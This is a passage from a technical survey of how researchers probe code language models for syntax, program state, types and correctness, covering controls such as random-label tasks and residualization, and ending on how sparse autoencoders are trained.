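A single mistake in the order of d can lower F1 far more than a wrong label. If the probe predicted all the labels correctly but the order (3, 1, 2) instead of (2, 1, 3), the first cut would fall after `selected`. The expression statement and the assignment would then span all four tokens, and the block would begin at `=`. Only the break statement would be recovered correctly, for an F1 of 0.25. A middling F1 may therefore come from a few misplaced cuts near the root of the tree, and the score alone is not enough to tell which parts of the syntax the probe misses.

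### What AST-Probe found

For each of three programming languages, Hernández López and colleagues used 20,000 snippets for training, 4,000 for testing and 2,000 for validation, with labels from tree-sitter. When the tokenizer split a word into pieces, they averaged the pieces' hidden states. The five pretrained models were encoders, which attend to the text in both directions. They left out CodeT5's decoder, the part that generates text. The table gives F1 for the best layer of each model with a 128-dimensional subspace.

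| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT's embeddings only | 0.3573 | 0.3658 | 0.4589 |
| CodeBERT with random layers | 0.3710 | 0.3642 | 0.4692 |
| CodeBERTa (6 layers) | 0.6679 | 0.6459 | 0.7846 |
| RoBERTa (trained on prose) | 0.6841 | 0.6580 | 0.7653 |
| CodeT5 | 0.7016 | 0.6706 | 0.7792 |
| CodeBERT | 0.7513 | 0.7186 | 0.8134 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.7545 | 0.7196 | 0.8218 |

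The baselines show how far the probe gets with little help from the model. Some constituents follow from the token itself, since `break` always forms a break statement. The random network keeps CodeBERT's trained embeddings and randomizes only the 12 layers above them. It scored about the same as the embeddings alone, so the probe could not build a good tree out of any mixture of the surrounding tokens. (Control tasks, in which the labels themselves are random, test the probe in a different way.)

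RoBERTa's score is harder to interpret. The model was trained on books and the English Wikipedia, yet it beat the random network by 0.31 on Python, compared with 0.38 for GraphCodeBERT. It also beat CodeBERTa, a smaller model trained on code, on Python and JavaScript. Hernández López and colleagues concluded that RoBERTa can capture some of the syntax of code. But the probe was trained on 20,000 labelled Python snippets. Prose also has brackets, nested phrases and words like "if" and "in", and the probe may have learned which of these general patterns go with which nodes of a Python tree.

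A high F1 is good evidence that the hidden states contain enough information to rebuild much of the tree, but much weaker evidence that the model learned Python's grammar from code. GraphCodeBERT's lead of 0.07 over RoBERTa on Python is more relevant to that question, though it reflects differences in both training data and training method.

F1 peaked at layers 4 and 5 for CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT and between layers 6 and 8 for CodeT5. CodeBERTa's best layers were also 4 and 5, but it has only six layers, so these are closer to the end than to the middle.

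The researchers then varied the size of the subspace from 8 to 512 dimensions. The best sizes were 64 to 128, or 8.3% to 16.7% of the 768 dimensions, and larger subspaces did worse. Hewitt and Manning saw accuracy level off at about the same size, but not fall. The penalty probably explains the difference, because a matrix with orthogonal rows of equal length cannot shrink dimensions that do not help, as an unconstrained matrix can. At 768 dimensions it would only rotate the space, so the distances would be those between the raw hidden states.

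Hernández López and colleagues find that their probe works best with 64 to 128 dimensions, and infer that models use only a small part of their space to encode the tree. The experiment doesn't establish that inference. With an F1 of about 0.75, the probe misses part of the tree, which may lie in the dimensions it discards.

### The dispute over trees without training

Besides the distance probe, Wan and colleagues tried to extract syntax trees from CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT without training anything. They measured how much adjacent tokens differed in either their hidden states or their attention weights, which show how strongly each token draws on every other. They then split the program at the largest difference and split each part the same way. Attention gave better trees than hidden states. On Python, trees from GraphCodeBERT's attention had an F1 of 51.34 out of 100, while always splitting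 off the first token gave 26.36. Since syntax trees of code tend to lean to the right, they also tried adding a bias in that direction, which raised the score to 54.80.

Hernández López and colleagues made two objections to Wan and colleagues' method. First, the predicted trees are binary and unlabeled, while the true ones are neither, so the score is hard to interpret. The score also depends on chance, because Wan and colleagues compared the trees by reducing each node to a pair of tokens, and where a branch held several they picked one at random. Second, the method uses all 768 dimensions of the hidden states, most of which may have little to do with syntax. This could explain why attention did better.

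Both objections are fair, but they apply to the untrained trees. The distance probe in the same paper learns its own linear map, so it can ignore unhelpful dimensions. The untrained method also has the advantage over AST-Probe that it cannot learn Python's grammar on its own, because it does not train on labelled trees. Wan and colleagues did, however, choose the best layer and distance measure for each model.

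Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, object to tree distance itself. In one of their examples, a function parameter `b` is as many edges from the word `return` at the end of the function as from the next parameter, `c`, though the two parameters clearly belong together. They also measured distances between CodeBERT's vectors for this condition and return statement:

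```c
if (a > b)
    return a;
```

The first `a` is two edges from `b` and four from the second `a`, but its vector is closer to that of the second `a` (a distance of 65.78, against 85.45 to `b`). This is a problem for methods that use raw distances, but not for a trained projection, which is meant to remove features such as a shared name. AST-Probe also avoids the objection to counting edges, because it uses the labels and the order of the heights.

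### What later probes found in other models

These results date from 2022 and come from small encoders, while most current code models process tokens from left to right. AST-Probe compares neighbouring tokens, and a left-to-right model has not yet processed the `=` when it reaches `selected`, so the scores above may not hold for such models.

Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, examined models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters on 3,000 Python programs. Instead of training classifiers, they used the clustering method that Wu and colleagues later adopted. They asked whether two tokens are siblings in the syntax tree, how many edges apart they are, and whether data flows from one variable to another.

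Distances between a keyword and an identifier were the hardest to predict. They depend on syntax, since `if` is two edges from the variable in `if ready:` and three in `if ready == done:`. Guessing among the five possible distances would be right 20% of the time. On GraphCodeBERT's last layer, accuracy was 79% for pairs two edges apart and 49% for pairs six apart. It was higher for identifying siblings (86%) and for detecting that one variable's value comes from another (94%).

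The attention weights had a similar gap. Earlier studies had counted only weights above 0.3, which leaves out more than 99.5% of them, so Anand and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 0.05. Even then, attention matched only 30% to 40% of the syntactic relations. It linked syntax tokens to one another and identifiers to one another, but mostly did not link syntax tokens to identifiers. In one example, `if` attended to the `is` in its condition but not to the variable being tested.

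Anand and colleagues also argue that the models encode syntax nonlinearly, which would undermine linear probes. Their evidence is that the method usually needed more clusters than labels, often twice as many. But the pattern is less uniform than they suggest, since four of the eight models in their table needed exactly five clusters for the five labels when the task was distances between keywords and identifiers.

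They found that the larger models encoded these relations worse than the smaller ones, and suggest that large models rely more on memorized code. The choice of layer may be part of the reason. Their main tables describe the last layer, which in a left-to-right model feeds directly into the prediction of the next token, and syntax may be easier to read from earlier layers.

The results of Ma and colleagues fit this explanation. The 2024 version of their study adds three larger models, including StarCoder and CodeLlama-7b, to four small ones. The larger models did not do much better on the probing tasks than the small ones, and their shallower layers did better than their deeper ones.

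Ma and colleagues also probed for relations beyond syntax, such as control and data dependence. In their example, a C function subtracts 1 from `a`, tests `if(a>10)`, and returns `a+b` if the test succeeds. The return statement is control dependent on the test because the test decides whether it runs. The test is data dependent on the subtraction because it uses the result. Their probe receives the tokens of two pieces of code and predicts whether such a relation holds between them. Small models recovered syntactic relations well, with a correlation between predictions and labels above 0.7 in many layers. Scores for dependence were lower and varied more, with CodeT5 and CodeBERT doing best. Scores were lowest for control flow, the order in which statements can run. The probe is a small neural network with its own attention layer, so it can compute more than a linear probe can, and its scores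 are not comparable with those of AST-Probe.

These studies also found syntax easiest to read at different layers. Ma and colleagues found that relations between two tokens were clearest at layers 2 to 4 of the small models, while a token's own syntactic role was clearest in deep layers. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, probed Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for the types of tree nodes and found fine-grained syntax weakest in the middle layers, where AST-Probe had found it strongest. The studies used different models, and their probes predicted different properties. There is probably no single layer for syntax, so a claim about layers needs to name the syntactic property and the model.

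Wu and colleagues removed some of these differences by comparing two models of similar size trained on the same amount of data. Their state space model, CodeSSM, saw only 256 tokens at a time in training but still had the best accuracy on data flow in programs of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. When trained on type prediction, CodeSSM lost syntactic information mainly about nearby tokens, where the transformer improved.

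To find out why, Wu and colleagues examined the filters that CodeSSM uses in place of attention. Each layer has one filter that runs forwards through the text and one that runs backwards. After training on type prediction, the early filters had shifted towards short ranges, apparently losing distant context. Changes to the architecture that prevent this shift raised F1 on type prediction by up to 2 points. The gain suggests the diagnosis was useful, though it does not prove that the lost relations caused the poor type predictions.

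### Other uses of the tree encoding

The three vectors can get very long. In *DeepCodeProbe*, Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024) studied small models built for software maintenance, such as finding duplicated code. For an input of 128 numbers, the binary tree could produce an encoding of more than 4,000 numbers, too many for a small probe to learn reliably. They skipped the binary tree and recorded each node's position, its children's positions and a vector for the node itself. Using this encoding, they found that the models had learned abstract patterns that helped with their tasks but only a limited part of the language's syntax. Making the models larger helped somewhat but led to overfitting and longer training.

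In *CoHalLo*, Jia, Sang and colleagues (2025) use the original encoding to find faulty lines in AI-written code, which may parse and run but still fail to do what the user asked for. They first train an existing code model, such as CodeBERT, to detect whether a program has such a fault. Next they fit a tree probe to the detector's hidden states and reconstruct a syntax tree from them. They assume that training the detector strengthens the syntactic information that matters for its prediction and weakens the rest. Differences between the reconstructed tree and the parser's tree should then show which parts of the program influenced the prediction. They convert these differences into a score for each line and rank the lines.

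The line ranked first was faulty in 42.5% of cases, and a faulty line was among the first ten in 83.3%. This was better than the baselines, which relied on language models. The second figure is less informative for shorter programs. If a program has 20 lines and one is faulty, ten lines chosen at random will include it half the time.

While earlier studies counted a mismatch between the two trees as a failure to find syntax, Jia and colleagues treat it as a clue to how the detector reached its decision. However, the probe also makes mistakes on ordinary code, and a mismatch may be one of them. The best F1 that Hernández López and colleagues reported for Python was 0.75. The ranking shows that the mismatches carry some information about where the faults are, but not that the detector relied on those parts of the program.

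## Checking that a probe's score comes from the model

A probe can score well on a property that the model does not represent. It may have learned the task by itself, or it may rely on names in the code or something else that correlates with the label. A probe can also do well on one benchmark and fail on another. Researchers have a check for each of these problems, though some of the checks have weaknesses.

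### Training the probe on random labels

A hidden state usually identifies the token it belongs to, so a probe can memorize which tokens get which label. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by training the same probe on a control task, in which each word is randomly assigned one label that it keeps wherever it occurs. The model cannot have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorize them.

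For the property "this name receives a value" in the loop, a random draw might give `total` a no, and `x` and `items` a yes:

| Occurrence | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| `total`, first line | yes | no |
| `x`, second line | yes | yes |
| `items`, second line | no | yes |
| `total`, third line | yes | no |
| `x`, third line | no | yes |

The real label of `x` depends on its context, while the control label depends only on the name. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

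Hewitt and Liang tried this on English part-of-speech tagging with 45 possible tags, using hidden states from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with a weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
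| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes did about equally well on the real task. But the large network also learned the random tags almost perfectly, so its 97.3% on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorized a good deal of the random tagging. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes, switches off random inputs during training. It did not help the large network, whose selectivity went from 4.5 to 4.1.

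The large network also often mistakenly tagged singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network combined separate signs of "plural" and "name" into a distinction that ELMo itself did not make.

### Comparing with an untrained model

Another baseline runs the same probe on a network with random weights, as Hernández López and colleagues did for syntax trees. Hewitt and Liang found that accuracy alone can mislead here too, by understating what training added. Their linear probe was almost as accurate on an untrained network (96.3%) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6%), but its selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo. Individual words are easier to recognize in the untrained network's hidden states, so the probe could rely more on memorizing words there.

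The same effect complicates comparisons between layers. ELMo's first layer scored 0.6 points higher than its second in accuracy but 5.4 points lower in selectivity. The layer at which a property appears to peak may therefore depend on whether the researcher plots accuracy or selectivity.

### What selectivity leaves open

Accuracy on a control task depends on the model's hidden states as well as the probe. A probe has to recognize words before it can recall the random labels assigned to them, and the hidden states affect how easily it can do that. Using control tasks to judge a probe assumes that the score on random labels reflects only the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that replaces the trained classifier with a prompt. The method scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. Judged by selectivity, the gap between those two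 scores, it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other evidence.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks and trains a probe on the earlier blocks to predict the next. A correct label takes 0.15 bits if the probe gave it a probability of 0.9, and 1 bit if the probability was 0.5. If a probe needs many examples to memorize its labels, the early blocks take more bits, even if its final accuracy is high. There is therefore no need to tune the probe's size for selectivity.

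### Changing what the commands mean

When a probe predicts a program's state after each command, the model's hidden states may contain that state. They may instead contain only a list of the commands so far, which the probe has learned to execute. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, call the second possibility the syntactic record hypothesis. Training a probe on random labels would not test this hypothesis, because the labels bear no relation to how commands combine, and a probe could not learn them by executing the commands.

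Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch on Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Their version has no loops or conditions, only five commands: `move`, `turnRight`, `turnLeft`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`. Each of the 500,000 training examples contains a specification, which is five pairs of 8 × 8 grids, followed by a random program of 6 to 10 commands that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The text never includes the intermediate grids that the program produces along the way. At the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of 10,000 new specifications.

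The researchers averaged the model's hidden states over all layers as it wrote each program. They trained probes to predict from these averages the direction the robot faces, its distance from the start, and whether an obstacle is in front of it. They report the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

They then invented two alternative languages with the same commands and different meanings. In the "flip" language, `turnRight` and `turnLeft` trade places. In the "adversarial" language every command changes: `turnRight` moves the robot, `move` and `putMarker` turn it left, and `turnLeft` and `pickMarker` turn it right. Here is a short program under all three, for a robot that starts facing north with no obstacles:

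| After the command | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | at start, facing east | at start, facing west | 1 north, facing north |
| `move` | 1 east, facing east | 1 west, facing west | 1 north, facing west |
| `turnLeft` | 1 east, facing north | 1 west, facing north | 1 north, facing north |

The hidden states stay the same, and only the labels for the new probes change. If the hidden states held nothing but a list of commands, a probe should learn to execute it as easily in one language as in another. The scores for the current state were:

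| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer MLP | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer MLP | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did best on the original language, so Jin and Rinard reject the syntactic record hypothesis. The flip language mirrors the original, so it should be about equally hard to execute, and a gap between the two is good evidence against the hypothesis. But a probe can compute the mirrored state from the original one fairly easily, which probably keeps the gap small. The adversarial language gives larger gaps, but four of its five commands turn the robot, compared with two in the original. This makes the robot's direction harder to track, which may explain part of the gap.

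A two-layer probe reached 76.1 for an alternative language the model had never been trained on and 82.3 for the original, so only the 6.2-point difference is evidence that the model tracks the robot.

The test caught a false positive about a fifth of the way through training, when the model wrote the same program, nine `pickMarker` commands, for every specification. The probes scored well because there was almost nothing to learn. They scored equally well on the flip language, so the difference between the two scores was correctly about zero.

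Jin and Rinard also report that the hidden states predict the robot's state after commands the model has not yet written. For two commands ahead, the two-layer probe reached 77.3, compared with 75.6 for guessing that nothing will change. The linear probe reached 60.1, below that baseline, so this result depends on the stronger probe.

### Names that contradict the type

Karel programs contain no variable names, but in ordinary code a name often gives the property away. Gorgone and Carcassi (2026), in *TypeProbe*, examined this for types. They generated 90,000 programs in three versions: Java, Python with type annotations and Python without. Each version has its own random names and values, so a probe cannot match them across languages. Every program has a gap in a function call, as in this example of the same form:

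```python
def f_a(s):
    return len(s)
def f_b(k):
    return k > 5
n = 12
y = f_?(n)
```

Only `f_b` fits, because `n` is an integer, and the result is a Boolean. The researchers trained linear probes on the hidden state at the marker for the gap the model has to fill. One probe predicts the argument's type, another the result's type, and a third which of the two functions belongs in the gap. The eight types are strings, Booleans, integers, floating-point numbers and lists of each. The models are SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) and CodeLlama (7 billion). The tokenizer had split a marker into four tokens, which hurt CodeLlama's first results, so the figures here come from the corrected runs.

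The table gives the selectivity for the argument's type, multiplied by 100. The first number is for random names, and the second is for names that contradict the type, such as `var_str` for an integer.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on Java | Annotated Python | Unannotated Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | Java | 87 / 71 | 68 / 51 | 64 / 53 |
| SantaCoder | annotated Python | 48 / 27 | 86 / 70 | 73 / 48 |
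| SantaCoder | unannotated Python | 73 / 53 | 86 / 77 | 85 / 76 |
| CodeLlama | Java | 87 / 74 | 77 / 36 | 73 / 39 |
| CodeLlama | annotated Python | 61 / 41 | 86 / 64 | 82 / 58 |
| CodeLlama | unannotated Python | 47 / 28 | 83 / 48 | 84 / 61 |

Selectivity here adds little information beyond accuracy. Hewitt and Liang gave each word one random label, but Gorgone and Carcassi always read at the same marker, so they drew a new random label for each example. A probe cannot learn such labels, so the control accuracy stays near the 12.5% expected from guessing. The selectivities in the table are therefore the accuracies minus about 12.5 points, and the highest possible value is about 87.5.

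The transfer from unannotated Python to Java is the most interesting result. These probes were trained without written types, yet SantaCoder's reached a selectivity of 73 on Java, or about 85% accuracy. This suggests that the two languages share a direction for each type. But part of what transfers may simply be the form of the value, since integers and strings look much the same in Java and Python. In the example above, the value `12` already identifies `n` as an integer.

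The result type is a better test, because unannotated Python doesn't state it and the model would have to work it out from the function's body. On this test, probes trained and tested on unannotated Python scored only 40 for SantaCoder and 44 for CodeLlama, getting a little over half of the answers right. In Java, the line with the gap declares the type of `y`, and the scores were 83 and 91. (The 91 is above the theoretical maximum, so that control probe must have scored below chance.) Probes trained on Java fell to 15 and 4 on unannotated Python, as one would expect if they had learned to read the declaration.

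Choosing the function was harder still. On unannotated Python, the probes were right 54% and 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These models apparently represent the types of values much better than the consequences of those types.

Names that contradicted the argument's type lowered every score for that type, by 9 to 41 points. The training programs had random names, so the probe could not have learned from them that a name predicts a type. More likely, a name like `var_str` shifts the model's hidden states towards "string". If so, the model's representation of a type mixes the value's actual type with the type its name suggests.

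### Removing a known confound

Probes for correctness have a different problem, because many things besides correctness correlate with passing tests. In Di Cicco's data, Qwen3-4B-Instruct passed 178 of the 444 tasks on its first attempt, and prompt length alone predicted these successes better than chance.

Di Cicco removed the effect of length with residualization. For each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state, Di Cicco fitted a straight line that predicts the number from the prompt's length, then subtracted the prediction. If the line for one number is 0.5 + 0.002 × length, it predicts 1.3 for a prompt of 400 tokens. If the actual number is 1.5, the probe receives the remaining 0.2. Di Cicco fitted the lines on the training tasks alone and applied them to the test tasks. Residualization lowered the probe's AUROC only from 0.881 to 0.842.

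Both figures come from nested cross-validation, which chooses the layer without using the test tasks. Di Cicco scored the length-only baseline the same way, so the comparison is fair.

Residualization removes only what varies linearly with length. Di Cicco also tried three more flexible models on length alone, and none did better than the baseline's 0.657, so length probably does not explain the rest of the probe's score.

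Problem difficulty might explain the probe's score. The tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems in three tiers from easy to hard. Di Cicco neither removed difficulty from the hidden states nor reported the score that the tier alone would give. At the end of the prompt, the model has processed only the problem, so a probe there can do well by recognizing problems that are hard for this model.

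### Recognizing hard problems or recognizing correct solutions

Pooling solutions to many problems into one AUROC hides whether a probe detects correct solutions or only easy problems. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in 9 of 10 attempts and a hard one in 1 of 10, and a probe gives every solution to the easy problem a score of 1 and every solution to the hard one a score of 0. Of the 100 pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution, the probe ranks 81 correctly and 1 wrongly, and 18 are ties. If ties count as half, its AUROC is 0.90. Computed only over pairs from the same problem, its AUROC is 0.5, because it cannot tell correct solutions from incorrect ones within either problem.

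Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, report both numbers. They had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b each write ten solutions per problem, ran the tests, and trained linear probes on hidden states from several positions. The table gives AUROC on LiveCodeBench problems, averaged over Python, C++ and Java.

| Where the probe reads | Qwen3-Coder, pooled | Same problem | gpt-oss, pooled | Same problem |
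|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the problem, before any code | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| End of the solution's code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| End of a prompt asking if the solution is correct | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |

For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem does as well as one given the finished code. The Qwen3-Coder score of 0.891 is very close to Di Cicco's 0.881, and the simplest explanation for both is that the probe predicts which problems the model will fail on. The gpt-oss probes were better because they could also rank solutions to the same problem.

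A control task could make the same distinction. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. As a control, the study trained other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by 0.284 AUROC on average for one model and 0.263 for the other. A similar control for correctness could shuffle labels among solutions to the same problem.

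Other correctness probes differ in how well they guard against difficulty:

- Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, classified finished functions as correct or incorrect with an accuracy of 0.64 to 0.69. Campos and colleagues point out that accuracy and F1 over many problems mix the two abilities in the same way as a pooled AUROC.
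- Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, reached an AUROC of 0.90 on LiveCodeBench at best, but the probes got worse on practical tasks that use software libraries.
- *On LLMs Internal Representation of Code Correctness* avoids the problem by making the probe choose the correct one of four solutions to the same task. It chose correctly for 41% to 61% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark, where chance is about 25%.

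The last result may also be confounded, because the correct solution was always the benchmark's reference solution and the three wrong ones came from language models. A direction that only separates reference solutions from model-written code could do well on such a test. However, the method also helped when it ranked a model's own samples. On BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical Python tasks, its best version raised the share of tasks solved by a single submission by 51.1%, while choosing a sample at random raised it by 32.5%.

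Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, followed up by making pairs that differ only in the fault. They made one small edit to each reference solution, such as changing `==` to `!=`, and kept the versions that failed the tests. On BigCodeBench, a direction fitted to these pairs separated new pairs of the same kind with high accuracy, but it did not help in choosing among the benchmark's original four candidates. A flipped operator may have little in common with the mistakes that models make, or the original direction may have relied on differences in style. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

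Ribeiro and colleagues also tested 576 combinations of model, data, prompt and way of computing the direction, and no combination was best everywhere. Averaging the hidden states over the whole solution worked best on BigCodeBench, while using the last token's hidden state worked best on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. If a model had one robust direction for correctness, how well that direction worked should depend less on such choices.

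*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* splits its data by task and retrains every probe on shuffled labels, which gives an AUROC of 0.50. This rules out probes that fit noise, but the probes could still be reading the difficulty of the task or the output of tests the agent has already run. The results for predicting later edits suggest that they read difficulty. For one of the two models, AUROC fell as the prediction distance grew to 25 steps, then stayed level up to 50 steps ahead, at about 0.52 on one benchmark and 0.60 on the other. A probe that detects hard tasks would produce this plateau, because a task's difficulty doesn't change between steps.

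### Moving to another benchmark or language

People usually apply correctness probes to code unlike the probes' training data. Campos and colleagues trained probes on LiveCodeBench and tested them on BigCodeBench, and the reverse. They also trained probes on solutions in one programming language and tested them on another, using different problems for training and testing. As a baseline, they asked the model whether its solution was correct and used the probability of "Yes".

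When the language changed, the linear probe's pooled AUROC fell from 0.878 to 0.790 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.859 to 0.693 for gpt-oss. The baseline hardly changed, at about 0.755 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.691 for gpt-oss, so the gpt-oss probe lost its advantage. A Qwen3-Coder probe trained on LiveCodeBench reached 0.656 on BigCodeBench, close to the 0.688 of a probe trained on BigCodeBench itself.

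On a new language, the probes mostly recognize hard problems. Every method had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.64 among solutions to the same problem, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 when solutions were pooled across problems. Such a probe could help decide which problems need more testing, but it would be little use for picking the best of ten solutions to one problem.

### A subspace trained to control the model's verdict

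Probes might transfer better if they read only the part of the hidden state that the model uses for its answer. Campos and colleagues tried this with distributed alignment search, which finds a subspace by intervening on the model. They asked the model whether a solution was correct, allowing only "Yes" or "No", and looked for a subspace that controls the answer.

The method runs the model on two solutions, the base and the source. At one layer, it replaces the part of the base's hidden state that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part of the source's, and then lets the run continue:

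```
new state = h_base + R Rᵀ (h_source − h_base)
```

The columns of R are mutually perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. With the single direction (0.6, 0.8) from the report's first example, a base of (2, 1) has a reading of 2.0 and a source of (−1, 0.5) has a reading of −0.2. The new state is (2, 1) − 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.68, −0.76). It has the source's reading of −0.2, and the part of the base perpendicular to the direction is unchanged.

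Training adjusts only R, keeping the model fixed, until the base run gives the source's verdict. If the source's verdict is "No" and the base's was "Yes", the answer has to change to "No", and if the verdicts agree, it has to stay the same. Campos and colleagues used six directions per layer and trained only on solutions that the model had judged correctly. They then fitted a probe to the six coordinates to predict the verdict. They trust the verdict on a new solution more when the probe's probability is further from 0.5.

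The table gives the pooled AUROC after each shift for predicting whether the model's verdict on a program is correct. This differs from predicting whether the program is correct, because a model that rejects a faulty program gives a correct verdict.

| Model | Method | New language | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Probability of the verdict | 0.643 | 0.552 | 0.669 |
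| Qwen3-Coder | Probe on the full hidden state | 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Probe on the subspace | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.695 |
| gpt-oss | Probability of the verdict | 0.536 | 0.598 | 0.544 |
| gpt-oss | Probe on the full hidden state | 0.668 | 0.478 | 0.476 |
| gpt-oss | Probe on the subspace | 0.646 | 0.599 | 0.605 |

The subspace clearly helped in one case, Qwen3-Coder on a new language. It beat the best method without interventions by 0.042 on average, with a margin of error of 0.021, and was ahead in all three splits of the data. At the same layer, the trained subspace scored 0.70 to 0.75, while three random subspaces of the same size scored only 0.48 to 0.61. So the gain came from which directions it used, not from using only six. However, the gain was mostly in recognizing problems on which the verdicts were unreliable. Within the same problem, all the trained methods scored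 about 0.62.

For gpt-oss, the subspace was no better than the full hidden state on a new language. It also gave no advantage with either model for predicting whether the program itself was correct.

A subspace can control the model's verdict and still carry almost no information about whether that verdict is right. In layers 17 to 21 of gpt-oss, swapping the subspace produced the intended verdict in 91% to 95% of cases, but a probe on it scored 0.52 to 0.58 on new languages, no better than a probe on a random subspace.

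## How a sparse autoencoder is trained

An SAE can be trained without labels, whereas a probe can find only the properties that a researcher has labelled. Each direction the SAE learns may represent a concept, which a person then has to name and test. An SAE needs a much larger network than a probe. For the smallest Gemma 2 model, a linear probe has 2,304 weights and an offset, while an SAE with 16,384 features has about 75 million weights for a single layer.

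### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a hidden state x into one activation per feature. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results:

```
activations:      f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
reconstruction:   x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec
```

W_enc holds one row of weights per feature, W_dec holds one direction per feature, and the two b vectors are offsets. The function σ sets negative or small activations to zero. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary.

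The loss has two terms:

```
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (penalty on the activations)
```

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes having many features active. Without it, an SAE with more features than the hidden state has dimensions could reconstruct every hidden state using nearly all its features, and individual features would not have to be interpretable. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

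To train an SAE, researchers run the language model over a large amount of text, store the hidden states from one layer, and adjust the SAE's weights by gradient descent. The language model's weights stay fixed. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained each 16,384-feature SAE on 4 billion tokens in batches of 4,096, or about a million steps. They shuffled the hidden states, left out the markers at the start and end of each text, and rescaled the vectors so that the same λ would suit different layers.

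They also kept every direction at length 1, as Cunningham and colleagues had done. Otherwise, an SAE could lower a penalty on the size of its activations without making them sparser, by halving the activations and doubling the length of its directions. Cunningham and colleagues used the same weights for the encoder and the decoder, partly because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be close to the one that defines it. Lieberum and colleagues started with matching weights and then let the two change independently during training.

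### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose hidden states have two numbers, and a model represents three concepts:

- "loop variable", with the direction (1, 0)
- "return value", with the direction (0, 1)
- "inside a comment", with the direction (−0.6, 0.8)

Suppose also that an SAE has learned these directions exactly and uses them in both its encoder and decoder, with no offsets. Token A is the `x` in `return x`, where `x` is a loop variable. Its hidden state is 1.5 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (1.5, 2).

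The encoder takes the dot product of token A's activation with each direction and gets 1.5, 2 and 0.7. The 0.7 is interference, since token A is not in a comment. If σ sets everything below 0.9 to zero, only the first two features stay active. The decoder then returns 1.5 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (1.5, 2), which equals the activation, so the squared error is 0.

Without the threshold, all three features are active. The decoder adds 0.7 × (−0.6, 0.8) and returns (1.08, 2.56), which gives a squared error of 0.49.

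The reconstruction is exact because the directions for "loop variable" and "return value" are at right angles. In the commented-out line `# return 0`, the `0` might have "return value" at strength 2 and "inside a comment" at strength 1, which gives the hidden state (−0.6, 2.8). These two directions are not at right angles, so the encoder computes strengths of 2.8 and 2.6 instead of 2 and 1, and the squared reconstruction error is 5.25. Training can reduce such errors by giving the encoder weights that differ from the decoder's directions.

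### Four ways to force sparsity

SAEs differ mainly in how they keep the number of active features low. The table applies the main methods to tokens A and B. Token B is a word in a comment, and its hidden state is (−0.6, 0.8). Its activations are 0 for "loop variable" (a negative value set to 0), 0.8 for "return value" and 1 for "inside a comment". The 0.8 is interference, and the other two activations are correct.

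| Method | Rule in this example | Token A: active features, error | Token B: active features, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU alone | set negative activations to 0 | 3, 0.49 | 2, 0.64 |
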